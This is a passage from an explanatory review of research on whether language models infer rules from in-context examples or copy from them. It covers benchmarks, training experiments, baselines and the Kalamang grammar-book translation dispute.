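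The Pythia models' answers did depend on the question. In another experiment, the question asked for a combination that appeared in the examples, such as "big, one". Yang and colleagues then replaced the model's internal representation of "one" with the representation of "many" from a second prompt. When the new combination was also in the examples, the Pythia models wrote it in 59% to 69% of cases. When it was the combination missing from the examples, they wrote it in at most 8% of cases, while Qwen3 8B wrote it in 91%.

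To test whether copying kept the Pythia models from combining the endings, the researchers replaced the output of 16 induction heads with output from other prompts. These heads match an earlier passage and copy what followed it. With the replacement, Pythia 2.8B wrote combinations from the examples 56% of the time, down from 81%. But it wrote the missing combination, which was the rule-based answer, only 11% of the time, up from 5%.

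### The order in which the abilities appear

OLMo-2 7B has public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They allowed Yang and colleagues to date each change:

| Change in OLMo-2 7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Starts its answer with the requested word | 11 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the first feature alone | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations from the examples at least half the time | 224 billion |
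| Usually gives the right ending for the second feature alone | 338 billion |
| Requested value gains more influence than the closest ending | 336 to 630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than by chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination on at least 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

On a second set of prompts, the model first ranked the missing combination better than chance at 1.8 trillion training tokens. On both sets, its accuracy stayed below chance for hundreds of billions of tokens after the question had become more influential than the nearest example. Wrong answers from early and later checkpoints can therefore have different causes.

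Unsurprisingly, writing the missing form comes last, because the model has to rank that form above everything else it could produce, including a word with a single ending. When the model only ranks given options, the form has just three rivals.

Yang and colleagues followed 17 training runs, seven of which ended above chance. In all seven, the requested value first became the stronger influence no later than the checkpoint where sampled accuracy passed chance. In the ten runs that ended below chance, it never stayed the stronger influence. The order is unclear in one of the successful runs, an older OLMo model, because the two influences stayed nearly equal for more than a trillion tokens. When the task used codes instead of endings, the two changes came at about the same time in OLMo-2 7B.

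The order also depends on how the model learns the task. When the researchers trained Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, its accuracy rose above chance after 10 or 20 steps, and the balance of influence changed at step 20. The gradual sequence seems to come from training on general text, where such exercises are rare.

### Which further training helped

Yang and colleagues continued the training of SmolLM2, a family of small open models, for about a billion tokens. They compared ordinary text with several changes to it:

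| Further training | Model size | P(copy) afterwards | Wrote the missing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | about .84 | 1% |
| Real passages that define a term and later use it | 1.7 billion | about .84 | 1% |
| 3% synthetic documents about made-up endings | 1.7 billion | .006 | 99% |
| Ordinary text, with a penalty on ten heads that favor copying | 360 million | .56 to .57 | 0% |
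| 3% synthetic documents that leave one combination out | 360 million | .13 to .27 | 71% to 84% |
| 3% synthetic documents that show every combination | 360 million | .19 to .27 | 65% to 77% |

The synthetic documents contain definitions of some endings, followed by questions that require words with those endings, and the answers are written out. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model with these documents brought P(copy) close to zero after only 50 million tokens. Real passages with definitions didn't help, probably because predicting their text rarely requires using the definition to answer a question.

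The penalty nearly eliminated the selected heads' attention to the conflicting ending, but the smaller model still never wrote the missing form. By contrast, the documents that showed every combination worked almost as well as those that left one out, so the models needed practice in answering questions from temporary definitions rather than practice with missing combinations.

The smaller model that trained on synthetic documents with a missing combination improved on both versions of the task, even though the documents contained no codes or Quechua. With small add-on sets of weights trained on the same kinds of documents, five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 91% and 100% on the original task. But the added weights brought no general improvement on other tests of combining parts. On SCAN, where a model must give the actions that match commands such as "jump twice", OLMo-2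 7B's score fell by 17 to 22 percentage points.

A different kind of training produced almost the opposite pattern of results. Yang and colleagues used a language model to turn real passages into short exercises that could be answered only from a definition in the exercise. In one exercise, California is renamed "Wisconsin" and Wisconsin is renamed "Washington", and the model has to give California's new name. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and trained a comparison model on the original passages.

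The exercises made the model better at sorting texts into categories with made-up names. Compared with the original passages, they raised accuracy by 17.6 points for a set of questions, 17.2 for encyclopedia entries and 3.7 for posts from Yahoo. Accuracy also rose when familiar category names had swapped meanings, so that relying on the usual meanings gave the wrong answer. But the model got no better at combining endings, and it lost a few points on reasoning about relations described in the prompt.

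Both results make it risky to treat one diagnostic as a measure of rule following in general. A developer could train a model to near-perfect scores on made-up endings without making it better at following redefined labels, or vice versa.

Extra training on copying doesn't seem to help models with other tasks either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed repeated strings of random tokens into the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. This strengthened induction heads in most of the smaller models but didn't consistently improve performance on tasks with examples in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list.

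### When the answer is missing from the examples

Another way to make copying fail is to leave the right answer out of the context. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* with 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in an example by chance. When the researchers excluded such examples, the accuracy of an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 15.1%, which means about a quarter of its original score had depended on having the answer in the context.

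A second model was trained with less reward for copying. Its training ignored every token that the model could have predicted by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the text, which removed 31.7% of the training signal. This model was much worse at repeating random sequences, but it scored 19.5% on the original tasks and 22.1% with the answer excluded. So a model can learn to produce new answers from examples even if its training rewards copying much less.

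Part of this model's advantage may come from a tendency to avoid repeating text. On the three tasks with whole sentences, it scored 9.4% when the answer could appear among the examples and 18.1% when it couldn't. A model that avoids every answer it has just read will do better on a test in which those answers are always wrong, so such a test should include some questions on which copying is right. In the refund example, the request for headphones on day 10 is one of these questions. A model that refuses it because the answer in the nearest example is "refund" has not followed the policy.

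Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, separated copying from several other strategies. They trained small transformers on sequences of facts such as "kb = i", in which the letters stand for elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few fixed laws. The letters' meanings change from one sequence to the next, so a network has to work them out from the facts in that sequence.

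A network could answer about 90% of the questions by copying an earlier fact when the context contained 200 facts, and 45% when it contained 50. Todd and colleagues therefore built sequences in which a question about "xy" never followed a fact about "xy" or its reverse, "yx". The network answered almost all of these questions correctly, though it had learned to do so only after a long period of low accuracy.

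The researchers then wrote questions that particular strategies could solve:

- Recognizing an element that changes nothing: if "dc = c", then "dp" must be "p". The network got at least 99% of these right.
- Ruling out answers that other facts have already used. It got 92% to 97% right.
- Chaining several facts together. It got only 57% to 60% right.

A single score for questions that copying can't answer would have hidden the weakness at chaining. The first two strategies are also rather different, and only the targeted questions show that the network had both.

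One attention head did most of the copying. If the exact fact was missing, this head copied the answer from the reversed fact. That works for groups in which order makes no difference, such as adding hours on a clock. It can fail for other groups. For example, turning a triangle and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first. Todd and colleagues found that the head raised the probability of the answer it attended to more than 97% of the time, even when that answer was wrong. When the network answers such questions correctly, other components must be outweighing the head.

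### Three circuits in a small network

Minegishi and colleagues followed a small transformer as it learned to work without a matching example. Each context contains four labeled items, followed by a fifth that the network has to label. The parameter *p*_B sets how often the fifth item is also among the first four. If *p*_B is 1 and each item's label never changes, the network can find the matching item and copy its label, which it learned to do in a single jump.

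When *p*_B is zero, the queried item never appears among the examples. The experiment described earlier used this setting. The network had to tell three tasks apart, and its accuracy rose from 30–40% to about 75% and then to 100%. A different circuit, or group of components that together carry out a computation, produced each level of accuracy. The first circuit relies on the labels the network has memorized for the queried item, one for each task, so its accuracy is close to one in three. The second also uses the labels in the examples, but not the items they belong to. In the third, the network's first layer joins each item to its label, and its second layer uses these pairs to identify the task.

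To check that the circuits caused these plateaus, the researchers trained networks that could each use only one circuit. Each network leveled off at the accuracy expected for its circuit, and the one restricted to the third circuit reached 100% almost immediately.

### What a network can do with the labels alone

A simplified case with two tasks shows why labels help even when the network can't match them to their items.

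Suppose that two warehouses, North and South, store the same ten products on shelves numbered 1 to 10. Each shelf holds one product, and no product has the same shelf number in both warehouses. A network has memorized both layouts. It reads the shelf numbers of four products in one warehouse, without being told which warehouse it is, and has to say where the kettle is. The kettle is on shelf 3 in North and on shelf 7 in South. Suppose the examples come from North, so the right answer is 3:

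1. The number 3 can't appear in the examples, because only the kettle is on shelf 3 in North.
2. Shelf 7 in North holds one of the other nine products. The examples cover four of these nine, so the number 7 appears with probability 4/9.
3. If 7 appears, some other product occupies that shelf. The kettle can't be there, so it must be on shelf 3.
4. If 7 doesn't appear, which has probability 5/9, the network has to guess between 3 and 7 and is right half the time.

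The network's accuracy is therefore 4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 1/2 = 13/18, or about 72%. It reaches this accuracy without using which product is on shelf 7. A network that matched products to shelves could identify the warehouse from one example and would always be right.

With *K* products instead of ten, the same argument gives an accuracy of 1/2 + 2/(*K* − 1). This is about 79% for 8 products, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues trained networks restricted to the label circuit for these three values of *K*, and the results matched the formula almost exactly. The formula doesn't apply to the plateau at 75% in their main experiment, which had three tasks and let several kinds of item share a label.

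In the warehouse case, every shelf number in the context is wrong for the kettle. A network that copied any of them would score zero, so the test rules out copying. But a network can still score 72% without using the link between examples and answers. So a model that does well on questions with no copyable answer hasn't necessarily learned the rule from the examples.

Shuffling the labels among the examples exposes the label shortcut. If the same four shelf numbers appear next to different products, a network that uses only the numbers gives the same answer as before. When Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels, accuracy rose during training at about the time the second circuit formed. They suggest that similar circuits explain why Min and colleagues found that language models did almost as well with random labels as with correct ones.

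That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from the small network. The clear stages also disappeared when the network had more attention heads. With two heads, one came to rely on the queried item alone while the other learned to pair items with labels, and total accuracy rose smoothly. So a smooth improvement in a large language model doesn't rule out shortcuts along the way.

Some evidence suggests that full language models pair examples with their labels. Minegishi and colleagues found the third circuit's attention pattern in GPT2-XL, an older model with 48 layers. Labels attended to their own reviews in early layers, and the final token attended to the labels in later layers. Attention patterns alone don't show what information the model used, but Gao and Gao provide stronger evidence from newer models. When they replaced one sentence in a prompt with a sentence of the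 opposite class and kept its label, the preference for the right answer fell by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats. Neither change would have affected a model that used only the labels. These prompts had just two classes, so pairing may be harder when a policy has many categories.

### Preferring an answer and writing it

P(copy) compares two candidate answers, so it can differ from the share of prompts on which a model writes the copied one. Pythia 410M has a P(copy) of .91 but wrote the copied form on only 13% of prompts. More often it wrote one ending and stopped. Qwen3 0.6B is evenly balanced between the two candidates but wrote either of them on only 11% of prompts. OLMo-2 13B ranked the correct form first on 79% of prompts but wrote it on only 33%. Some models can evidently rank the better of two answers higher before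 they can reliably produce it.

Other work also finds that the scoring method matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often choose the correct answer in popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question, and that the ranking of several models changes when they have to write their own answers. Yang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they never show their models the list of candidates and only compare the probabilities of the four forms.

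Comparing probabilities can also underestimate a model. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compares this method with a prompt that shows a model two sentences and asks it to choose. Small models did poorly when asked, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better than their probabilities suggested. A customer-service model has to write a decision, so the right thing to score is the decision it writes. Probabilities are useful for seeing how close the model came to a different decision.

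A more serious limit is that the tasks are narrow. Models can also fail to combine parts in tasks that don't involve made-up endings. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that open models usually had trouble combining skills that a prompt demonstrated separately, partly because they didn't recognize which skills the question required. But Qwen3 8B already ranks the correct form first on all 320 prompts with endings, so this test can't distinguish between the leading models of late 2026. It also requires an immediate answer, whereas many current models reason at length first.

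Applying a policy also takes more than joining two endings. For the headphones on day 25, the nearest example gives the wrong answer, as in the tests above, but a model can't piece together the 21-day limit from fragments of the examples, because that number is only in the written policy.

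## Do the examples determine the rule, and can the model state it?

Suppose the shop's model saw only the three refund examples, without the written policy. They show that the shop refunded a full-price purchase on day 12 and refused to refund another on day 45. Every limit from 12 to 44 days fits those examples, so granting a refund on day 25 would break the policy's 21-day limit but still be consistent with the examples. To show that the limit is 21 days, the examples would have to include a refund on day 21 and a refusal on day 22.

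The three examples therefore fail the identifiability condition, because they don't contain enough information to recover the intended rule. When a test fails this condition, a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model can't infer rules. Even when a test meets the condition, a right answer is weak evidence that the model inferred the rule if it could have copied the answer from the examples.

### Which examples a solver needs

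*HERO'S JOURNEY*, by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), is a text-based adventure game designed to meet this condition. The player has to defeat a guardian, and only one weapon will work. The right weapon depends on the guardian's class, such as ranger or captain, and on its role, such as prophet or chirurgeon (an old word for surgeon). The game never states the rule, so the player has to infer it from accounts of earlier fights. Suppose there are two accounts:

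- A large red weapon defeated a ranger prophet.
- A short purple weapon defeated a captain chirurgeon.

The player now faces a ranger chirurgeon. Four simple rules fit both accounts, and each one selects a different weapon:

| Rule | Weapon for the ranger chirurgeon |
|---|---|
| Class sets the size, role sets the color | large purple |
| Class sets the color, role sets the size | short red |
| Class sets both | large red |
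| Role sets both | short purple |

A third account, in which a short red weapon defeated a captain prophet, is enough to choose between them. This guardian differs from the captain chirurgeon only in role, and their weapons differ only in color, so role sets the color. It differs from the ranger prophet only in class, and their weapons differ only in size, so class sets the size. The player therefore needs a large purple weapon.

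Zheng and colleagues use a graph to state the general condition. It has a point for each class and each role, and a line joins a class to a role whenever a demonstration shows them together. All the points must be connected, whereas the first two accounts leave two separate pieces. With three classes and three roles, connecting the six points takes at least five demonstrations. The benchmark shows six of the nine possible pairs and tests the other three.

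The same condition applies when class and role each add to the weapon's size. If a ranger prophet requires size 4, a merchant prophet size 3 and a merchant berserker size 2, then a ranger berserker requires 4 − 3 + 2 = 3. Without the merchant prophet, no shared class or role would connect the other two guardians, and the ranger berserker could require any size.

The examples needed depend on the rule. In the "override" task, one special role always calls for the same weapon, whatever the class. That role has to appear with at least two classes, because a single example would also fit a rule that the class in that example always calls for that weapon. In the "conditional" task, the class determines whether the role sets the weapon's size or its color, so each class must appear with at least two roles, and each role with both kinds of class.

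### Determined only within a family of rules

Even the three accounts don't exclude a special exception for ranger chirurgeons, just as past sums don't exclude "quus". Examples can determine a rule only within some family of permitted rules. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) specifies this family. In one kind of task, a hidden rule rewrites strings of letters, and what happens to each letter depends only on that letter and the *k* − 1 letters before it. For example, with *k* = 3, a rule might change "b" to "a" whenever it follows "ba", so that "bab" becomes "baa".

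For such a rule, the "characteristic sample" consists of every string of up to *k* letters with its output. With an alphabet of "a" and "b" and a window of three, the sample has 15 strings, including the empty one, and "bab" is the only one the rule changes. Known algorithms can recover the rule from this sample, but only if the window is three letters long. If it might be four, the rule could make an exception for "abab", which is too long to be in the sample. Hua and colleagues therefore tell the model both the family and the value of *k*.

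Models can struggle to find the rules even when the examples contain enough information to determine them. With four letters, a window of four and three rules to find, the characteristic sample has about 340 strings, and Hua and colleagues supplied twice as many. The newest model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, stated 73% of the correct rules. But its complete set of rules reproduced all the examples for only one hidden function in ten, and the five other models never produced a set that did.

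A guarantee that a puzzle has a unique solution may not mean that its examples determine the rule. In *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) write each hidden rule as a program, write a second program that reverses it, and check that the second restores the original input. They prove that a task that passes this check has a unique solution. The proof shows that the rule determines the output, but it doesn't exclude other rules that fit the same examples.

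One of their own illustrations shows the difference. The examples are [1, 2] → [2, 4] and [3, 4] → [6, 8], and the intended rule is to double each number. But the rule [*a*, *b*] → [*a* + *b* − 1, 2*b*] also fits both examples, and it is reversible too. Both rules turn [5, 6] into [10, 12], so a correct answer to that question can't show which rule the model used. For [5, 9], doubling gives [10, 18] and the other rule gives [13, 18].

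Ma and colleagues recognize that several rules can fit the same examples, and they treat the simplest one as correct. The best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 40.9% of the tasks, and some of its failures may be due to ambiguous examples. For one group of variations with highly structured inputs, accuracy rose to 54.8%, nearly three times the baseline. Ma and colleagues think these inputs left fewer rules that fit the examples.

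### Measuring success against guessing

Zheng and colleagues use a measure called contextual bias to estimate how often a model would be right if it picked at random from the weapons in the demonstrations. If *D* is the set of different weapons shown and *d*\* is the right one, the guess succeeds with probability 1/|*D*| when *d*\* is in *D*, and 0 otherwise. Contextual bias is the average of this probability over many prompts. If the demonstrations always show four different weapons and include the right one in half of the prompts, the contextual bias is ½ × ¼ = 0.125. When class sets the size and role sets the color, each pair of class and role has its own weapon, so the right weapon is never among those shown and the contextual bias is zero.

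Players who choose the wrong weapon can try again, so winning eventually doesn't prove much. Zheng and colleagues therefore also measure how quickly a player succeeds. Let *n*_tries be the number of options that a player without the rule would have to try to be sure of winning, and let *t* be the attempt that succeeded:

normalized efficiency = (*n*_tries/*t* − 1) / (*n*_tries − 1)

A win on the third of nine permitted tries has an efficiency of (9/3 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.25. Efficiency ranges from 1 for a win on the first try to 0 for a win on the last. The main score is the share of games won multiplied by the average efficiency of those wins.

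A score of zero is a misleading baseline because a guesser scores zero only when it needs every try. A player who tries *n* options in random order, without repeating any, is equally likely to find the right one on any of the *n* attempts. By the formula, this player's expected score is (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)/(*n* − 1), which is 0.23 with nine options and 0.42 with three.

### Models and people in the game

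The benchmark has eight tasks. Four hide the rule for choosing a weapon. The other four hide an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon, and use the same four kinds of rule. Each task has 20 versions with different names and examples. Each prompt also contains four irrelevant episodes that follow no pattern.

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini-3.1-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick, Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo3.1-32B. The guessing scores in the table come from the formula for random order:

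| Task | Permitted tries | Guessing in random order | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, sizes add up | 5 | 0.32 | 0.13–0.85 | 0.63 |
| Weapon, size and color separate | 9 | 0.23 | 0.20–0.93 | 0.75 |
| Weapon, conditional | 6 | 0.29 | 0.23–0.38 | 0.57 |
| Weapon, override | 4 | 0.36 | 0.25–0.83 | 0.78 |
| Extra step, repetitions add up | 3 | 0.42 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.61 |
| Extra step, action and timing separate | 4 | 0.36 | 0.00–0.12 | 0.57 |
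| Extra step, conditional | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00–0.26 | 0.62 |
| Extra step, override | 4 | 0.36 | 0.04–0.47 | 0.58 |

On three of the weapon tasks, the best models did far better than guessing and beat the human average. On the other five tasks, no model beat random-order guessing by more than 0.11. Several models did much worse than guessing on the extra-step tasks, so they must have some problem besides not knowing the rule.

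People scored an average of 13 percentage points above the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, across all eight tasks. They led by 30 points when asked to state the rule. But only seven people took part, and each tried one version of a task, so a single person could move a task's average by up to 14 points. The comparison also leaves out the leading models of late 2026. Zheng and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens, which gives a model little room to reason.

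A second experiment varied the number of demonstrations shown to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. They saw no demonstrations, a third of the number needed to identify the rule, two-thirds, the full number, or twice that number. On most tasks, scores mostly rose until the rule became identifiable. On four tasks, doubling the demonstrations after that did not improve scores. This leveling off fits rule learning better than a general benefit from more examples.

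In the conditional weapon task, by contrast, scores peaked when the demonstrations were still incomplete and then fell, following the curve for contextual bias. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models were probably copying weapons from the demonstrations.

A model can do well on this task by copying, even when the examples determine the rule. In the complete set, the right weapon is always among the six shown, because another guardian with the same role and the same kind of class needed it. A model that copied only from guardians with the same role would have two weapons to choose from. It would succeed on the first try half of the time and on the second try otherwise, for an average score of (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. That is better than the human average of 0.57, although the model would never have worked out what the class does. A high score on this task would therefore be weak evidence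 that a model had learned the conditional rule.

### Baselines that only match text

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) compares language models with a program that looks for matching text, a less crude strategy than guessing among the items shown. The paper uses randomly generated artificial languages, each defined by a machine with three internal states that reads a string of the letters "a", "b" and "c" and accepts or rejects it. Because the languages are random, familiarity with a particular one is unlikely to help a model.

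In one task, each letter comes with a mark, which is 1 if the string so far belongs to the language and 0 if it doesn't. The model has to supply the last mark. If the language consists of strings with an even number of "a"s, the prompt might be:

a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

The last "a" is the sixth, so the answer is 1. A program called a 3-gram gets this right without counting anything. It looks up the last two symbols, "0a", which occur together twice earlier, and outputs 1 because 1 came next both times. An *n*-gram looks up the last *n* − 1 symbols and outputs the symbol that most often came next. If it finds no match, it tries a shorter sequence.

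In the other task, the model sees 30 accepted strings and has to complete a new one so that the machine accepts it. The results were:

| Method | Last mark correct | Valid completion |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every three-state machine | 96.4% | 100% |
| 6-gram | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Best language model without hints | 88.7% (Qwen 2.5-7B) | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| GPT-5 without hints | 83.6% | 77.9% |
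| GPT-5 with its best hint about the structure | 96.7% | 87.5% |

The method in the first row keeps every three-state machine that fits the examples and chooses the answer by a vote among them. Its high scores show that the examples nearly always contain enough information to determine the answer, so ambiguity can't explain why the language models did worse than the *n*-grams.

The hints explain part of the gap. When given a hint about what kind of machine produced the marks, GPT-5 did as well as the exhaustive search. Its main difficulty on that task was evidently working out what sort of rule to look for. The *n*-gram program didn't have to work this out, because its designers had built it to use recent symbols. On the completion task, however, GPT-5 remained slightly behind the 4-gram even with its best hint.

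The newest model that Gupta and colleagues tested was GPT-5, released in August 2025, and they tested it on only 30 languages. Ma and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues, tested some newer models on other hidden-rule tasks, but scores on those tasks can't be compared with these *n*-gram baselines. The results therefore don't show that the leading models of late 2026 would score lower than an *n*-gram model.

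Gupta and colleagues used written explanations to examine how Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled a language in which "a", "b" and "c" stand for 0, 1 and 2, and a machine accepts a string if its sum is divisible by 3. The prompt described the machine as a house with three rooms. The model often relied on local patterns, such as "a" leaving the mark unchanged. It was right 93.5% of the time when such patterns settled the answer and 43.8% when they didn't. None of its 1,000 explanations mentioned a sum.

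### Is a stated rule better evidence than a correct answer?

A stated rule is more useful to a tester than a correct answer because it gives an answer for every case it covers, so the tester can see where it differs from the intended rule. Beger and colleagues compared models' stated rules with the intended ones in a study of grid puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached correct outputs with unintended or incorrect rules in 27% of cases, about as often as o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 19%.

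In one puzzle, the intended rule was to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked for the examples and the test, but it would fail if the bottom shape were more fully visible. In another puzzle, the examples left only two plausible outputs, a line at the top or a line on the right, so even a wrong rule would succeed about half the time.

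Among o3's correct outputs, 21% came with a rule that fit every demonstration but wasn't the intended one, and only 6% came with a rule that didn't fit. In the first group, the examples alone did not determine the intended rule, so these cases are also a problem for the test. Counting them against o3 requires assuming that a solver should prefer humanlike concepts, such as objects and their positions, to patterns in the numbers that encode the colors. That is reasonable for a test of humanlike abstraction, but it is a stricter standard than finding a rule that fits. People also had an advantage, because they saw colored images rather than numbers.

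Asking a model to state the rule can also show that it found the right one even when its answer is wrong. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Many of the failures came from misreading the image, such as getting the size of the grid wrong.

The usual objection to relying on stated rules is that a model may use a rule it can't state. People speak grammatically without being able to explain most of the grammar they use, and MIRAGE found models that answered new cases better than they stated the rule. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng and colleagues asked for the rule in a separate prompt, and another model graded the reply from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct), with half credit for a partial description. Across models and tasks, these grades had a moderate correlation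 of 0.54 with the efficiency scores. But there were large exceptions:

| Model and task | Efficiency score | Stated-rule score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash, weapon with override | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, weapon with size and color separate | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, extra step with action and timing separate | 0.03 | 0.42 |

When a model succeeds at a task but scores low on stating the rule, Zheng and colleagues regard the result as consistent with copying. Copying is a plausible explanation for Gemini, because the demonstrations in the override task include the right weapons. It doesn't explain Llama's success, because the right weapon never appears in the demonstrations for Llama's task, and guessing in random order would score only 0.23. Llama seems to have combined a size from one example with a color from another more often than it could state the rule.

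GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern. It could partly describe the rule but almost never won efficiently, perhaps because it failed to apply the part it could describe. A model can also state a rule that played no part in its answer, for example by choosing an output first and then writing a rule to fit it. The rules that models stated for the grid puzzles nearly always matched their outputs, but a match alone doesn't show that the rule came first.

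A stated rule may also describe only the attempt it came from. Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times and classified each stated rule as intended, unintended, incorrect or unclear. Each model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles.

If stated rules guide behavior, making a model work on its rule before it acts should change the result. Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to propose several rules, check each against the demonstrations and choose the best. Its efficiency score rose from 0.42 to 0.87 on the weapon task with separate size and color, and from 0.33 to 0.65 on the weapon task with an override. The method didn't reliably help on the extra-step tasks. Asking the model for its current hypothesis before every action didn't help overall. Checking a rule against the examples may therefore matter more than stating one.

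A tester can also check a stated rule by looking for a case that would prove it wrong. Many unintended rules in the grid puzzles used the order of the numbers that stood for colors. If models actually use such rules, replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols should lower their scores, even though the puzzles stay the same. Beger and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2. In two runs on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle collection, its accuracy fell from 77% and 81% with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. On the related but harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%.

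The drop supports the prediction, although strings of unusual symbols may also be harder for a model to read. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without the digits, so numerical shortcuts can explain only part of its success.

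## Does a written rule add anything to the examples beside it?

The shop's prompt contains both the refund policy and three examples, so a correct answer could come from either. A tester can separate their effects with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what changes. The tester runs four versions of the prompt: with both the rule and the examples, with the rule alone, with the examples alone, and with neither. The last two are no-rule controls, which show how often the model succeeds without the rule.

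- *Rule alone against neither* shows whether the model can use the rule when it has no examples to copy.
- *Examples alone against neither* shows what the examples contribute on top of the model's habits.
- *Both against examples alone* shows what the rule adds to the examples.
- *Both against rule alone* shows what the examples add to the rule.

If the rule adds nothing to the examples, the model may have ignored it, or the examples may already have been enough to answer the test item, as they are for headphones on day 10. The tester should therefore compare the four prompts separately on diagnostic items, such as headphones on day 25.

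A policy's benefit can look small in an overall score. If only five of 100 requests are diagnostic, and adding the policy lets a copying model get four of them right instead of none, its score rises only from 95% to 99%.

Adding a rule also makes the prompt longer, and extra text on any subject can distract a model or make it more cautious. A good control replaces the rule with an irrelevant passage of the same length, such as the shop's terms of delivery. Replacing it with more examples tests whether the rule is the best use of that space, which is a different question.

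### The grammar-book dispute

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts, so language models are unlikely to have learned it in training. It has a 500-page grammar, though, with explanations of how the language works and more than 1,000 example sentences translated into English. For the 2024 benchmark Machine Translation from One Book, Tanzer and colleagues gave models material from this grammar and asked them to translate.

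*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) lists the main scores for translation into Kalamang, on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with a reference translation. The score in the original benchmark was 45.8, and a linguist doing the same task scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context could hold the whole grammar, later scored 59.1. It may have read the grammar and applied it, but it could also have copied from the book's more than 1,000 translated sentences.

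Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, therefore split the book into its explanations and its examples. They tested a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 100 sentences, and used a stricter overlap score that takes some account of word order:

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
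| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations alone raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 11.6 points, but adding them to the examples raised it by only 3.6 points. For translation into English, the explanations alone raised the score by 14.8 points, but adding them to the examples lowered it by 0.3 points.

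The paper's headline figure for translation into Kalamang is even smaller, at +0.7 points. This is the whole book's gain over a tidier version of the examples, which scored 33.7. In this version, each sentence has a gloss that labels the parts of every word. For example, the gloss for "sor=at" is "fish=OBJ", where "OBJ" shows that "at" marks the object of the verb. Because these examples already contain some grammar, the 0.7 points measure what prose explanations add to annotated examples.

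Leaving out the examples lowered the score far more than leaving out the explanations. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored about 8 points lower with only the explanations than with only the examples, and almost 12 points lower than with the whole book.

Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.6 points to vocabulary. Across their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations mention some words that the examples lack. Other results fit this account. A plain word list of 9,000 tokens scored 29.1 for translation into Kalamang, well above the explanations. A prompt with five example sentences chosen for each word to be translated used only about 800 tokens and scored 38.9, more than the whole book. A small translation model trained on the examples without the explanations scored 34.2.

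They also found no significant effect of prompt length, though they had too few versions of the book to detect any but a very strong one. Their results for Guarani, a language Gemini could already translate to some extent, suggest that extra text can make translation worse. Translating into English, Gemini scored 41.3 with no help, 41.8 with a Guarani grammar's examples, 38.7 with the whole grammar and 34.5 with only its explanations. The explanations presumably interfered with the model's existing ability.

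Models may still be able to use written rules. The example sentences in a grammar illustrate its explanations, so a model may be able to get the same information from either. The Kalamang grammar was also written to describe the language for linguists and has no instructions for translating. When models wrote glosses for Kalamang sentences, adding the book's explanations to its examples lowered accuracy from 45.4% to 40.1%, but adding a standardized list of the language's grammatical features to the examples raised it to 46.1%. The form of the rules may therefore matter, though a gain of 0.7 points is weak evidence.

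### A new domain and a worked analysis

Later work with natural languages mostly matched the findings of Aycock and colleagues. In a follow-up by Hus and Anastasopoulos, which Shaw and colleagues summarize, GPT-4 Turbo translated 16 languages. In all but three cases, it did better with a dictionary and the grammar's example sentences than with the full grammar book.

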